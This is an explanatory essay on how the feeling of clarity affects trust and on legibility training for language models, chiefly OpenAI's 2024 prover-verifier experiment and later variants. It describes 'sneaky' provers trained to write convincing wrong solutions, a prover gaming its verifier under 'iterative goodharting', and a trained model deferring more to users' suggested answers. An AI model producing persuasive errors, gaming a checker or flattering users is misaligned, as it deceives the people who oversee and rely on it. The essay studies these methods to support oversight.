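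Research on company reports suggests that clear writing can help people use what they read. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* (Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2017) reviews an experiment in which Rennekamp wrote more and less readable versions of a financial report. Readers of the clearer version judged the firm more favorably if the news was good and less favorably if it was bad. The harsher judgments after bad news suggest that clarity doesn't simply make everything more agreeable. But readers were also more likely to trust a clear report, which would benefit a dishonest firm as much as an honest one.

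Okuhara and colleagues recommend plain language, legible type and a few key points for health leaflets, partly because these make the leaflets more persuasive. Persuasion is a reasonable aim when the advice is sound. However, most of the 30 experiments in their review measured outcomes such as liking, trust and willingness to act, so they offer little evidence on whether clear leaflets help readers recognise bad advice.

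### When a feeling of clarity ends an inquiry

*The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, gives a reason to worry about readers who no longer want to ask an expert. Nobody can investigate everything, so people need some way to decide when they have looked into a matter enough. Nguyen argues that they rely on the feeling of clarity, which normally comes with understanding, and stop investigating when they have it. Someone who can produce that feeling without the understanding can therefore get people to stop before they find the flaws in an idea.

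Nguyen also describes how this can be done. People who understand a subject can classify new cases quickly, see connections, come up with explanations and pass them on to others. A false system of ideas can make all of this feel easy. A conspiracy theory, for example, has a ready explanation for every event, including any evidence against the theory. Nguyen's other main example is institutions' use of simple numbers. A single score for a school is so easy to compare and quote that people may stop asking whether it measures what they care about.

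It is often sensible to stop checking an explanation once it seems clear. Suppose a reader has 100 explanations, of which 20 are flawed, and a close look would expose any flaw. The reader looks closely only at the explanations that feel unclear, which are 15 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones. The reader finds three quarters of the flaws with 35 close looks instead of 100. Now suppose somebody polishes the flawed explanations until only two of them feel unclear. The reader takes 22 close looks, finds two flaws and misses 18. Being good at checking doesn't prevent this, because the reader never looks closely at those 18.

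Scharrer and colleagues' results support the first part of Nguyen's argument, since people who read easier texts felt less need to ask further questions. But the results don't show that these readers stopped asking too soon. A better test would give people sound and flawed explanations in clear and unclear versions, let them look things up, and record how often they checked and how many flaws they found.

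Unclear writing can also end an inquiry, because readers give up. Someone who can't follow an argument can't find a false step in it, and has to accept the conclusion on trust or ignore it. Nguyen advises people to become suspicious of ideas that feel too satisfying, much as they have learned to be wary of food that tastes too good. But a correct explanation of something puzzling can also be very satisfying, so suspicion only helps if it leads people to check the explanation rather than just reject it.

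### When ease is a good sign

True statements may be easier to process than false ones because people encounter them more often. Most speakers say what they believe, and an invention has only one correct date but many possible wrong ones, so people are more likely to hear the correct date repeatedly. This argument is weaker for popular myths, where many people repeat the same error. It gives no reason to trust clear print, since publishers can print falsehoods as clearly as facts.

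Another argument is that the truth is easier to express. Someone who understands how a thing works can often explain it simply, while someone defending a false account has to explain away the facts that contradict it. But this holds only if the reader knows those facts. For example, saying that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun is simpler than explaining the tilt of its axis. That account is false, but readers can see the problem only if they know that the Earth is closest in January or that Australia has summer in December.

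If people have learned from experience to trust statements that are easy to process, new experience should be able to reverse that. Unkelbach tested this in 2007. Participants first judged statements with obvious answers, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and learned after each one whether they were right. The true statements were always in low contrast and the false ones in high contrast. Participants then judged statements that few people could be sure about, without feedback, and rated the low-contrast ones true more often. In a further experiment, people given the same contrast training judged repeated statements less likely to be true than new ones. This suggests that people can learn to take ease as a sign of either truth or falsehood, and that they had treated ease from contrast and ease from repetition as the same signal.

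Later work showed that the effect of repetition is harder to unlearn than the effect of contrast. Vogel and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which participants had the same training, but the test varied contrast and repetition together. Participants reversed their response to contrast but still believed repeated statements more than new ones. Repetition lowered the criterion from −0.13 to −0.49, meaning that people became readier to say "true", while d-prime stayed close to zero. In a companion experiment, students trained directly on repeated falsehoods and answered nearly all of them correctly, but they still leaned towards "true" for repeated statements that they could not judge. This may be because one laboratory session did not outweigh a lifetime in which familiar claims were mostly true.

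These experiments also depended on immediate and accurate feedback. People reading the news or a medical leaflet rarely learn which statements were false, so they have little chance to discover that ease of reading has become a misleading sign of truth.

### Does hard-to-read text improve reasoning?

If ease makes people careless, difficulty might make them think harder. Alter and colleagues reported that people reasoned more accurately when problems were in a hard-to-read font, but other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. The early studies also counted only correct answers, whereas *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) used signal detection theory.

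The researchers gave 76 students 64 syllogisms, short arguments whose conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises. Someone might argue, for example, that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because things other than flowers also need water. People often accept arguments like this because they already believe the conclusion, a tendency called belief bias. Half of the students read the syllogisms in large, bold black type, and the other half read them in a smaller, light grey italic script.

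The students also rated their confidence in each answer. This let Trippas and colleagues drop the assumption that the impressions from valid and invalid arguments vary equally. Their measure of discrimination is

d_a = √[2 ÷ (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

where H and F are now the shares of valid and invalid arguments that a student accepts, and s is the width of the bell curve for invalid arguments divided by the width for valid ones. If the widths are equal, s is 1 and the formula gives ordinary d-prime.

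The hard font made students worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Discrimination was 0.92 with the clear font and 0.51 with the hard one. Given one valid and one invalid argument, students would pick the valid one about 74% of the time with the clear font and 64% with the hard one. The hard font did not make students noticeably more sceptical (the average criterion was about −0.22 with the clear font and −0.27 with the hard one), so they were no more reluctant to accept invalid arguments. Belief bias did not change significantly.

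Students with lower scores on a separate reasoning test did especially badly when the conclusion was believable. Their discrimination fell from 0.56 with the clear font to 0.04 with the hard font, which is close to guessing. That comparison involves small groups, and the main result comes from one modest experiment that found the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The experiment is evidence against using bad print as a remedy, but it doesn't prove that bad print always harms reasoning.

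Antes and colleagues note that some of the reported benefits of hard-to-read text may have arisen because unusual print attracts attention. If so, the benefits would probably fade once all text was printed that way. Hard-to-read print can also discourage people from acting on good advice. In another experiment that Okuhara and colleagues review, people who read exercise instructions in a difficult font expected the exercise to take longer and were less willing to make it part of their day.

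## Training a model to convince a small checker: OpenAI's 2024 prover-verifier experiment

In the experiments on print, wording and simplified science, researchers controlled how clear each text was. When a model is trained to convince a reader, the clarity of its writing depends instead on what training rewards, which might be empty polish as much as sound reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues ran the most direct test of this at OpenAI in 2024. They trained a large model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model would accept, then gave people limited time to judge whether the solutions were correct. People judged these solutions more accurately than those of a model trained only to get the right answer. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about solutions that a model writes to mislead.

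### Completeness and soundness

The design goes back to interactive proofs, a field of theoretical computer science that studies how a weak but trustworthy verifier can get help from a powerful prover that it can't trust. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a way to train neural networks. The verifier earns a reward for correct answers, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. In one example, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of whichever patch looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it.

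Coordinates are useful because the verifier can easily confirm them, much as a reader can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Written solutions give a prover more ways to mislead, since they contain wording and layout as well as steps to check.

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability for written solutions. Let x be a problem, π(x) the prover's solution to it, and v(x, z) the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The prover is checkable for that verifier if two conditions hold:

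Completeness: for every x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.

Soundness: for every prover π′ from the same family of models, and every x, if π′(x) is incorrect then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

In signal detection terms, completeness requires a hit rate of 100%, and soundness requires a false acceptance rate of zero even when another model writes solutions designed to fool the verifier. Both conditions are necessary because a verifier could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything. Completeness also requires the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this confuses correctness with checkability, because a model could fail on some problems and still give checkable solutions to the rest.

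No real model meets either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for a prover that is usually right, a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions, and a low false acceptance rate under a limited set of attacks, which is a much weaker form of soundness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every possible prover from those that limit only the average error over a range of tasks. A verifier with a low average error may still have a weakness that an adversarial prover could exploit every time.

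### A round of training

The prover and the verifier were both GPT-4-family models that had been lightly trained on mathematics, including derivations written by people. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The researchers combined a standard set of grade-school word problems with 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT. They trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half.

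In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem. Its training uses the same formula as reward models in human-feedback training, except that which solution should score higher depends on the known answer rather than a person's preference.

The researchers train the prover next, with instructions that randomly assign it a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, it earns the most reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but these must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The researchers then add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting state, and begin another round. Because errors that fooled the verifier in one round become training examples in the next, the sneaky prover has to find different ones.

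OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, a sneaky solution correctly found that Shawna was 9, then multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In round 3, a sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Someone who checked only the multiplications would catch the first error but miss the second, because all the arithmetic in the later solution is right.

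The exact reward matters because it determines how much the prover gains from being convincing. Kirchner and colleagues tried three versions. In the main one, the prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem, the verifier scores them, and the average score of the batch comes off each score. A solution that is still above zero earns its adjusted score if it suits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. Every other solution earns −1, even if it suits the role. Here is an invented batch of four:

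| Solution | Verifier's score | Adjusted score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B, incorrect | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, correct | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D, incorrect | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover earns a positive reward only for a solution that is both correct and convincing. But it loses more for solution C, which is correct and unconvincing, than for solution B, which is wrong and fairly convincing. The researchers prioritized convincingness because training went better that way.

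In the helpful role, polish raises the prover's reward when the solution is right and lowers it when the solution is wrong. In the sneaky role, polish raises the reward when the solution is wrong. If solutions from both roles are equally polished, polish no longer indicates which ones are correct. A verifier retrained every round can then learn to ignore it, unlike the readers in the earlier example of polished statements, who kept trusting fluency after it had become useless.

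### What the theorem guarantees

In theory, whether this works depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies and see the problem. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game, each with a different order. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing, it can pick the strategy that always gives that problem's answer, so it never learns to check anything. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, because any pattern in them would help the verifier tell true claims from false ones. Anil and colleagues call this second failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much material that nobody can tell what is true.

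The game works best when the verifier chooses its strategy first, before seeing the problem, and anticipates the prover's best response. Game theorists call a stable outcome of this kind a Stackelberg equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in their version of the game, such an outcome is equivalent to completeness and soundness.

The argument for soundness is by contradiction. Suppose that, at equilibrium, some incorrect solution would get a score above zero. A sneaky prover maximizing its reward would write that solution or a more convincing one, and the verifier would lose points for scoring it above zero. But the verifier could have avoided any loss by judging every solution perfectly, so this can't be an equilibrium.

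This proof requires a prover that can write any solution to any problem, so that it never overlooks a convincing error. It also assumes that the verifier's ability is unlimited, so a perfect strategy is always available to it. That is a very strong assumption about a small language model, which the experiment uses because it is weak. The reward must also rank every solution that suits the prover's role above every solution that doesn't. The main reward breaks this rule, as solutions B and C show. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't match the theory and that training may not find an equilibrium.

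In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day identify another problem with the one-message game that Anil and colleagues devised and OpenAI's experiment follows. If the verifier may make occasional errors, an equilibrium no longer guarantees a valid way of checking, even where one exists. In their counterexample, one problem comes up so often that the verifier does best by getting it right at the expense of rarer ones. It then accepts false claims in those rarer cases, though its average error stays low. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method, but evidence that it works has to come from the experiment.

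### What people could judge in 45 seconds

For the main human study, the researchers took solutions from the starting model, the helpful prover after each round, and a comparison model at two points in its training. The comparison model began as the same starting model but was trained without a verifier and rewarded only for correct final answers. For each model and problem, the researchers used at most one correct and one incorrect solution. They left out problems for which a model's 128 attempts were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round.

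Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors and gave each equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, with 45 seconds to judge each one. The contractors could not use calculators or scratch paper and got no feedback on their accuracy. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgments, or more than 200 per person.

The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They became slower at judging the comparison model's solutions and, OpenAI reports, made nearly twice as many errors. That model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Late in training, most of what it wrote was unintelligible, although it still reached the right answers. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, which are the ones people most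 need to be able to check.

People judged solutions faster and more accurately with each round of checkability training, the researchers' name for the prover-verifier rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems. The training therefore avoided most of the loss of legibility caused by rewarding correctness alone, but it didn't make solutions easier to judge than the starting model's.

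### What balanced accuracy shows

Because half of the solutions were correct, the contractors' accuracy was simply the average of two rates:

accuracy = ½ [H + (1 − F)]

Here H is again the hit rate and F the false acceptance rate. If both rise by ten percentage points, the figure stays the same, so a rewrite like A, which only makes every solution more likely to be accepted, does not improve it.

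A shift in the threshold can still change balanced accuracy if people start out too strict or too lenient. Suppose that d-prime stays at 1.5 and that readers start out strict, accepting only 40% of the correct solutions and 4% of the incorrect ones. Their balanced accuracy is 68%. If they relax to a neutral threshold, they accept 77% of the correct solutions and 23% of the incorrect ones, and their balanced accuracy rises to 77%. They are no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and they now accept almost six times as many incorrect solutions.

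A threshold shift like this could explain part of the results, since people who can't make sense of a solution may well click "false" when time runs out. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because only a very large shift would produce a moderate change in accuracy. Separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions would show how much the threshold moved, but Kirchner and colleagues report only overall accuracy for each model. The results make it likely that checkability training improved discrimination, but they don't show whether the false acceptance rate fell.

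The choice of problems probably made the improvement harder to find. As the prover got better, there would have been more easy problems that it solved on every attempt, and those problems then dropped out of the study. The remaining problems would have been harder for people too.

It is also not entirely clear which judgments counted as correct. Kirchner and colleagues define a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one, but they asked the contractors to judge whether the whole solution was valid. If they marked the judgments by final answers, as seems likely, a contractor who rejected a solution for a bad step was marked wrong whenever its final answer was right. In their sample task, the solution correctly works out the total weight of five animals and a container, but along the way it states that the pink frog is a green toad. The instructions told contractors to be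 lenient about language, so the expected answer was presumably "true".

### Solutions written to mislead

All the incorrect solutions in the main study were ordinary mistakes by models trained to be right. Soundness is about incorrect solutions from a prover trying to fool the verifier. To test this, the researchers trained new provers purely as attackers, with three different rewards. The attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. The researchers note that they could not test every possible attack.

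Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to be sound except in one place. When GPT-4 rated small portions of each solution, the worst portion still scored very low in later rounds, but the average portion scored higher. The later errors still varied in how easy they were to spot. In one solution from late in round 3, the prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, which added a gallon to the paint that two flatmates had to buy. Another solution from the same stage included the claim that November has 11 days. The verifier gave both solutions high scores, but a person in a hurry would probably catch only the November error.

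Kirchner and colleagues state in their abstract that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as the model's training progressed. The evidence comes from an earlier pilot study with only 10 contractors, which the researchers themselves call potentially flawed. The contractors had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. They may have grown tired or careless by the later rounds, which would look the same in the results as solutions becoming harder to catch. Practice could also have improved their judgment and hidden part of a real decline. The main study avoided this problem by assigning solutions at random and limiting each person to four hours, but it included no sneaky solutions.

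Even a flawless version of the pilot would have needed correct solutions from the same rounds for comparison, because people might just have become more willing to accept any solution. The pilot is weak evidence for the claim, though the claim is plausible because a stronger verifier eliminates the crude errors first.

This leaves soundness for human readers almost untested. The good human data concern honest mistakes, and the data on deliberate deception come from the pilot. The gap matters because training produces a single model that can be a helpful prover or a capable deceiver, depending on its instructions. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that all such games involve training a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier at least some of the time, and that this could carry over to manipulating people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover's flawed solutions to train models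 that write critiques.

### Style as a shortcut

A verifier can score well in training without learning any mathematics if correct and incorrect solutions look different. After the first round, most of the correct solutions in its training data come from the helpful prover and most of the incorrect ones from the sneaky prover. If the helpful prover writes "First, we need to find" and the sneaky prover writes "Let us begin", the verifier can learn to recognize these phrases instead of checking the reasoning, and the helpful prover is then rewarded for using the right phrases.

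To test whether this happened, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess which role had produced each solution. They measured how often it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the first round the figure came close to 1, so even a very weak model could tell the roles apart. In the last round it stayed near 0.5, which suggests the shortcut had mostly disappeared. This is some of the best evidence in the experiment that the final verifier was not relying on a simple difference in style between the roles. The verifier could still have been influenced by features of style that both roles shared and that raised the score of any solution, right or wrong.

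The outcome depended on the reward. In another version, a solution earned the verifier's score if it matched the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and a fixed penalty of −2 if it did not. This reward fits the theorem better because matching the role always takes priority over convincing the verifier. But the two roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that each role quickly settled into its own style, and that the verifier learned nothing about correctness from these styles. They had tuned their training mixture for the main reward, not this one, so the comparison may be unfair. They did not test these solutions on people.

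The third version dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for its score from the verifier. The researchers called it "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. This version is the closest of the three to ordinary human-feedback training. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. By then the prover had found a way to write wrong solutions that the verifier scored higher than correct ones. The researchers then retrained the verifier on those failures, and over several rounds it generally became harder to exploit.

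People did not become significantly better at judging the solutions from this version. But this result comes from the same 10-person pilot and covers only three rounds, so a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. It therefore does not establish that rewarding convincingness alone improves the checker without helping people, while rewarding correctness and convincingness together improves the checker and helps people. Nobody tested the two kinds of solution on the same people under the same conditions, which would have been the most direct way to find out whether the reward for correctness makes the difference.

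The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable with a ten-thousandth. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father repeatedly says that it will introduce useful notations and define useful concepts, then gives his age as 385 dollars. The text is fluent, but it would persuade only the verifier. Verifiers as large as the prover also failed to become more robust, and the provers trained with them were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They add that poor settings could also be the cause.

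A small model can give high scores to solutions that would convince few people. Early in round 1, the verifier gave a high score to a rambling solution that tried to answer a question about lemonade sales from the meaning of the word "lemonade". Perhaps legibility carries over from small models to people because later rounds remove these weaknesses, leaving only errors that any hurried reader might miss. If so, a prover trained against a verifier that stops improving too early would learn habits that are useless to people, and it would be hard to determine the right amount of training without testing people along the way.

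### The legibility tax

Checkability training made the model more legible but improved its accuracy less than training only for correctness did. Kim and Lee put accuracy at 60% after checkability training and 80% after training only for correctness. According to OpenAI, checkability training achieved half the improvement of correctness training, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The idea comes from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) by Jan Leike, who later co-wrote the OpenAI paper. Leike uses "performance tax" for any ability a model loses when developers make it behave more as they intend, and suggests measuring the loss by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If a model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match its old performance, the tax is 100%. Leike thinks even a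 10% tax might be too much for a company with competitors, because customers would go elsewhere.

A large enough tax can cancel out the benefit of legibility. Suppose that readers accept 85% of the correct solutions and 15% of the incorrect ones from the checkable model, and 70% and 30% from the other model. These rates are invented, but they have people making twice as many errors with the less legible model, roughly as OpenAI found. For 100 problems, the results are:

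| Model | Correct solutions | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to be checkable | 60 | 51 | 6 |
| Trained only for correctness | 80 | 56 | 6 |

Readers of the less legible model accept no more wrong solutions than readers of the checkable one, and they accept five more correct ones. They miss a larger share of the errors, but their model makes only half as many. If both models were right 60% of the time, readers would accept 12 errors from the less legible one instead of six. On these figures, legibility is worth having if it reduces accuracy only slightly, or if there is reason to fear that a model will give wrong answers on purpose.

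The loss of accuracy may not be inevitable. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated it, because their model had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. If a model could reason freely first and a second model then turned the result into a readable solution, little or no accuracy might be lost. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read. Kim and Lee found an even larger loss when they trained much smaller models with a similar method. Those models reached 22.3% accuracy, against 57.0% for a model trained for correctness. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check, so their result confirms only the loss of accuracy.

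### Easy problems with known answers

The researchers chose a 45-second limit to make the solutions hard to check, but lacking time is different from lacking ability. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 180 words in 45 seconds, so some of the trouble with the correctness-only solutions may have been their length. If so, a reader with more time would do better. The limit also makes it hard to separate ease of reading from ease of checking. Plain wording leaves a hurried reader more time to examine the steps, so it can help them tell correct solutions from incorrect ones even if the reasoning is no clearer. To separate the two, researchers could rewrite the comparison model's solutions in plain language without changing the steps, and see how much of the difference remained.

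Another limitation is that the problems were at grade-school level. An adult can find the age of Shawna's father in a few seconds by multiplying 3 by 3 by 5, and can then judge a solution by its last line. Contractors were told that they didn't need to solve the problems themselves, but they could. People who can solve a problem depend less on the explanation than they would with an advanced proof or a large piece of software. The experiment therefore shows less about its intended subject, the supervision of models that are more capable than their users.

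The method also requires correct answers in advance. They determine which solution the verifier should prefer and whether the prover has fulfilled its role. Even the version that rewarded only convincingness used them to retrain the verifier between rounds. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where known answers are rare or expensive to obtain, such as in questions of judgment. They hope that a model trained to write legibly about problems with known answers will also write legibly about other problems, but they trained on a single set of mathematics problems and did not test this. The habit of laying out each step might carry over to legal arguments or medical advice, but the steps there are often claims about the world that a reader can't confirm from the page. A model could keep the orderly layout without giving the reader anything more to check.

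## Later legibility training: a separate translator, several listeners and automatic scores

OpenAI's prover had to find an answer and explain it in the same text, which may be why training it to be checkable reduced its accuracy so much. Kim and Lee split these jobs between two models. The solver learns only to get answers right, and the translator rewrites the solver's rough solution in a form that a small verifier can check.

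Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept every correct solution the translator writes, which addresses Kim and Lee's objection to OpenAI's definition. Soundness is unchanged. A new condition, faithfulness, requires the translation to end with the solver's answer. This is a narrow sense of the word, because a translator could satisfy it by inventing a different argument for the same answer.

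The translator learns two roles, much as OpenAI's prover did. In the faithful role it writes a convincing case for the solver's answer. In the sneaky role it sees the correct answer and writes a convincing case for a different one. Kim and Lee prove that at the equilibria of this decoupled game, the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. Like OpenAI's theorem, their proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

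In the experiment, the solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and the verifier was about a fifth of that size. After training on grade-school mathematics, the solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, up from 9.6% for the untrained model. The translations were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of OpenAI's method.

The translations could hardly have scored much lower than the solver, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it, which it did on 99.8% of the test problems. The 56.9% therefore reflects reliable copying and doesn't measure whether the translator's text supports the answers. The gap between 57.0% and 22.3% is also hard to interpret. The model in the older method could not reason before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of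 the lost accuracy.

### Arguing for a wrong answer

If a solver is right 57% of the time, a faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer on 43 problems out of 100, which is the same thing the sneaky translator does. A real verifier makes mistakes, and a translator that was always rewarded more for convincing text would learn to exploit those mistakes in both roles. In theory, this problem disappears at equilibrium, because the verifier gives every incorrect solution a score of zero and neither role gains anything from persuasion.

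The reward that Kim and Lee use in practice tries to prevent this. The translator writes four versions of a solution, and the researchers rescale the verifier's scores so that the four have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version with the wrong answer for its role earns −2, and so does any version with a below-average score. In the faithful role, each remaining version earns

(2c − 1) × v′

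where v′ is the rescaled score, and c is 1 if the solver's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward for a convincing version thus becomes a penalty when the solver is wrong. Here is an invented batch in which all four versions keep the solver's answer:

| Version | Rescaled score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
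| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| D | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, A gets a lower reward than B, so the translator has an incentive to be less persuasive. But C and D, which convinced the verifier least, still get the lowest rewards. A rescaled score can't exceed about 1.73 in a batch of four, so with these settings even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer gets a higher reward than any that is less convincing than average. Training reinforces a version if its reward beats the average of the other three, and A's still does, narrowly (−1.34 against −1.48). The change of sign removes most of the incentive to be as persuasive as possible, but gives the translator no incentive to make the solver's mistake easy to see.

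The change of sign also depends on known answers, as OpenAI's training did, because c records whether the solver was right. Without known answers, training could only reward convincing text in every case, including the 43 in which the text defends an error. After training, the translator isn't given the correct answer, so it can make its argument less convincing only if it detects a flaw in the solver's reasoning. In that case, a plain warning would be more useful to the reader.

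One of Kim and Lee's samples shows how little of a solution the verifier may need. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The trained solver multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, then added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gave the 42, worked out the 126 and then answered 168. The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same two steps and answered 126. The correct solution is shorter than before, but it now leaves out the addition, the one step that separates it from the incorrect solution.

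That is a single example, and most people could fill in the addition themselves. Kim and Lee report that translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they ran no human study. Nobody knows whether people would find the translations easier to check or would just accept more of them, right or wrong, as with rewrite A.

### Reasoning that other models can follow

Researchers can test whether other models can use a solution, instead of asking a verifier whether it looks right. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called REMUL. A speaker model writes its reasoning and an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three listener models continue from each cut without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker gets a point each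 time a listener reaches the same answer, up to a maximum of nine.

This reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer that all nine continuations reach gets nine points, more than the five points for a correct answer that only five reach. Training on this reward alone made the models less accurate, and when a reward for correctness was added, they improved little on either. Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore trained for correctness in a separate step that used only the final answers, not the reasoning.

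REMUL mainly aims for faithfulness in a broader sense than Kim and Lee's, meaning that the written reasoning reflects how the model really reached its answer. One test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. If the model then changes its answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. For the speaker model Qwen3-14B, REMUL raised the share of changed answers whose reasoning mentioned the hint by an average of 2.5 percentage points over four sets of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

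Some of these gains are tiny. On the hardest set, the share rose from 56.7% (34 of 60 cases) before training to 59.3% (35 of 59) after. Only the logic puzzle set had more than a thousand cases, and its rise from 67.3% to 70.1% could still be chance. The model also changed its answer to match a user's suggestion more often after training (41.8% of the time, up from 38.6%). Sivakumaran and colleagues point out that a model may do better on the hint test simply because it defers to users more.

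Two other tests interfere with the reasoning. The researchers either stop the model early and make it answer, or insert a mistake and let it continue. Both should do more damage if the answer depends more on the reasoning. After REMUL they did, by an average of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Early stopping did more damage on three of the four sets, which is also evidence against a shortcut in which the speaker states its answer in the opening lines for the listeners to copy. With that shortcut, stopping early would do less damage.

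None of this shows that the reasoning is easier to check. The speaker still earns a point when a listener continues from a false step to the speaker's wrong answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* that people tend to prefer explanations that lead other models to the same answer. This is some evidence that similar explanations help both people and models, but people may prefer an explanation because it is pleasant to read.

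### What an automatic legibility score measures

Sivakumaran and colleagues also report that REMUL made reasoning more legible. They measured this with Emmons and colleagues' scale, on which a language model scores reasoning from 0 (gibberish) to 4 (completely understandable). Converted to percentages, the average score rose by 0.9 points to 94.1, though it fell slightly on one of the four sets. One step on the scale is worth 25 points, so the average gain equals raising about one piece of reasoning in 28 by one step.

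Emmons and colleagues designed the scale as a warning system, in case new training methods lead models to reason in gibberish, in code or in a language the user doesn't speak. When they encoded good reasoning as strings of characters, translated it into an invented language or replaced its words with nonsense, the legibility score dropped to between 0 and 50%. When they deleted paragraphs or important steps, legibility often stayed high, but there was a fall in coverage, a companion score that rates whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. These tests did not include clear prose with a false step added.

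Their instructions to the rating model include an example with a false step. A model uses Pythagoras' theorem to find that a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 has a hypotenuse of 5. It then writes that this is wrong and uses a non-existent "Newton's law of triangles" to get 2.92. If its final answer is still 5, the text gets full marks for both legibility and coverage.

This kind of score can't distinguish a checkable argument from a smooth one, and Emmons and colleagues state that legibility is not a measure of correctness. If someone changes one digit in a clear solution, it is just as easy to follow, so it should get the same mark. Coverage is closer to checkability because readers can't check a missing step, but an argument can include every step and still get one wrong. The library translation would probably lose a mark for coverage and keep full marks for legibility.

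The scores also leave little room for improvement. The five models that Emmons and colleagues tested scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility. Such high scores are fine for a warning system, which should react only when something goes wrong, but they make the scale a poor way to compare training methods. Emmons and colleagues also advise developers not to train models on the score, because a model might learn to produce whatever the rater scores highly. REMUL avoids that problem because its developers used the score only to measure the results.

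### Planting an error and asking readers to find it

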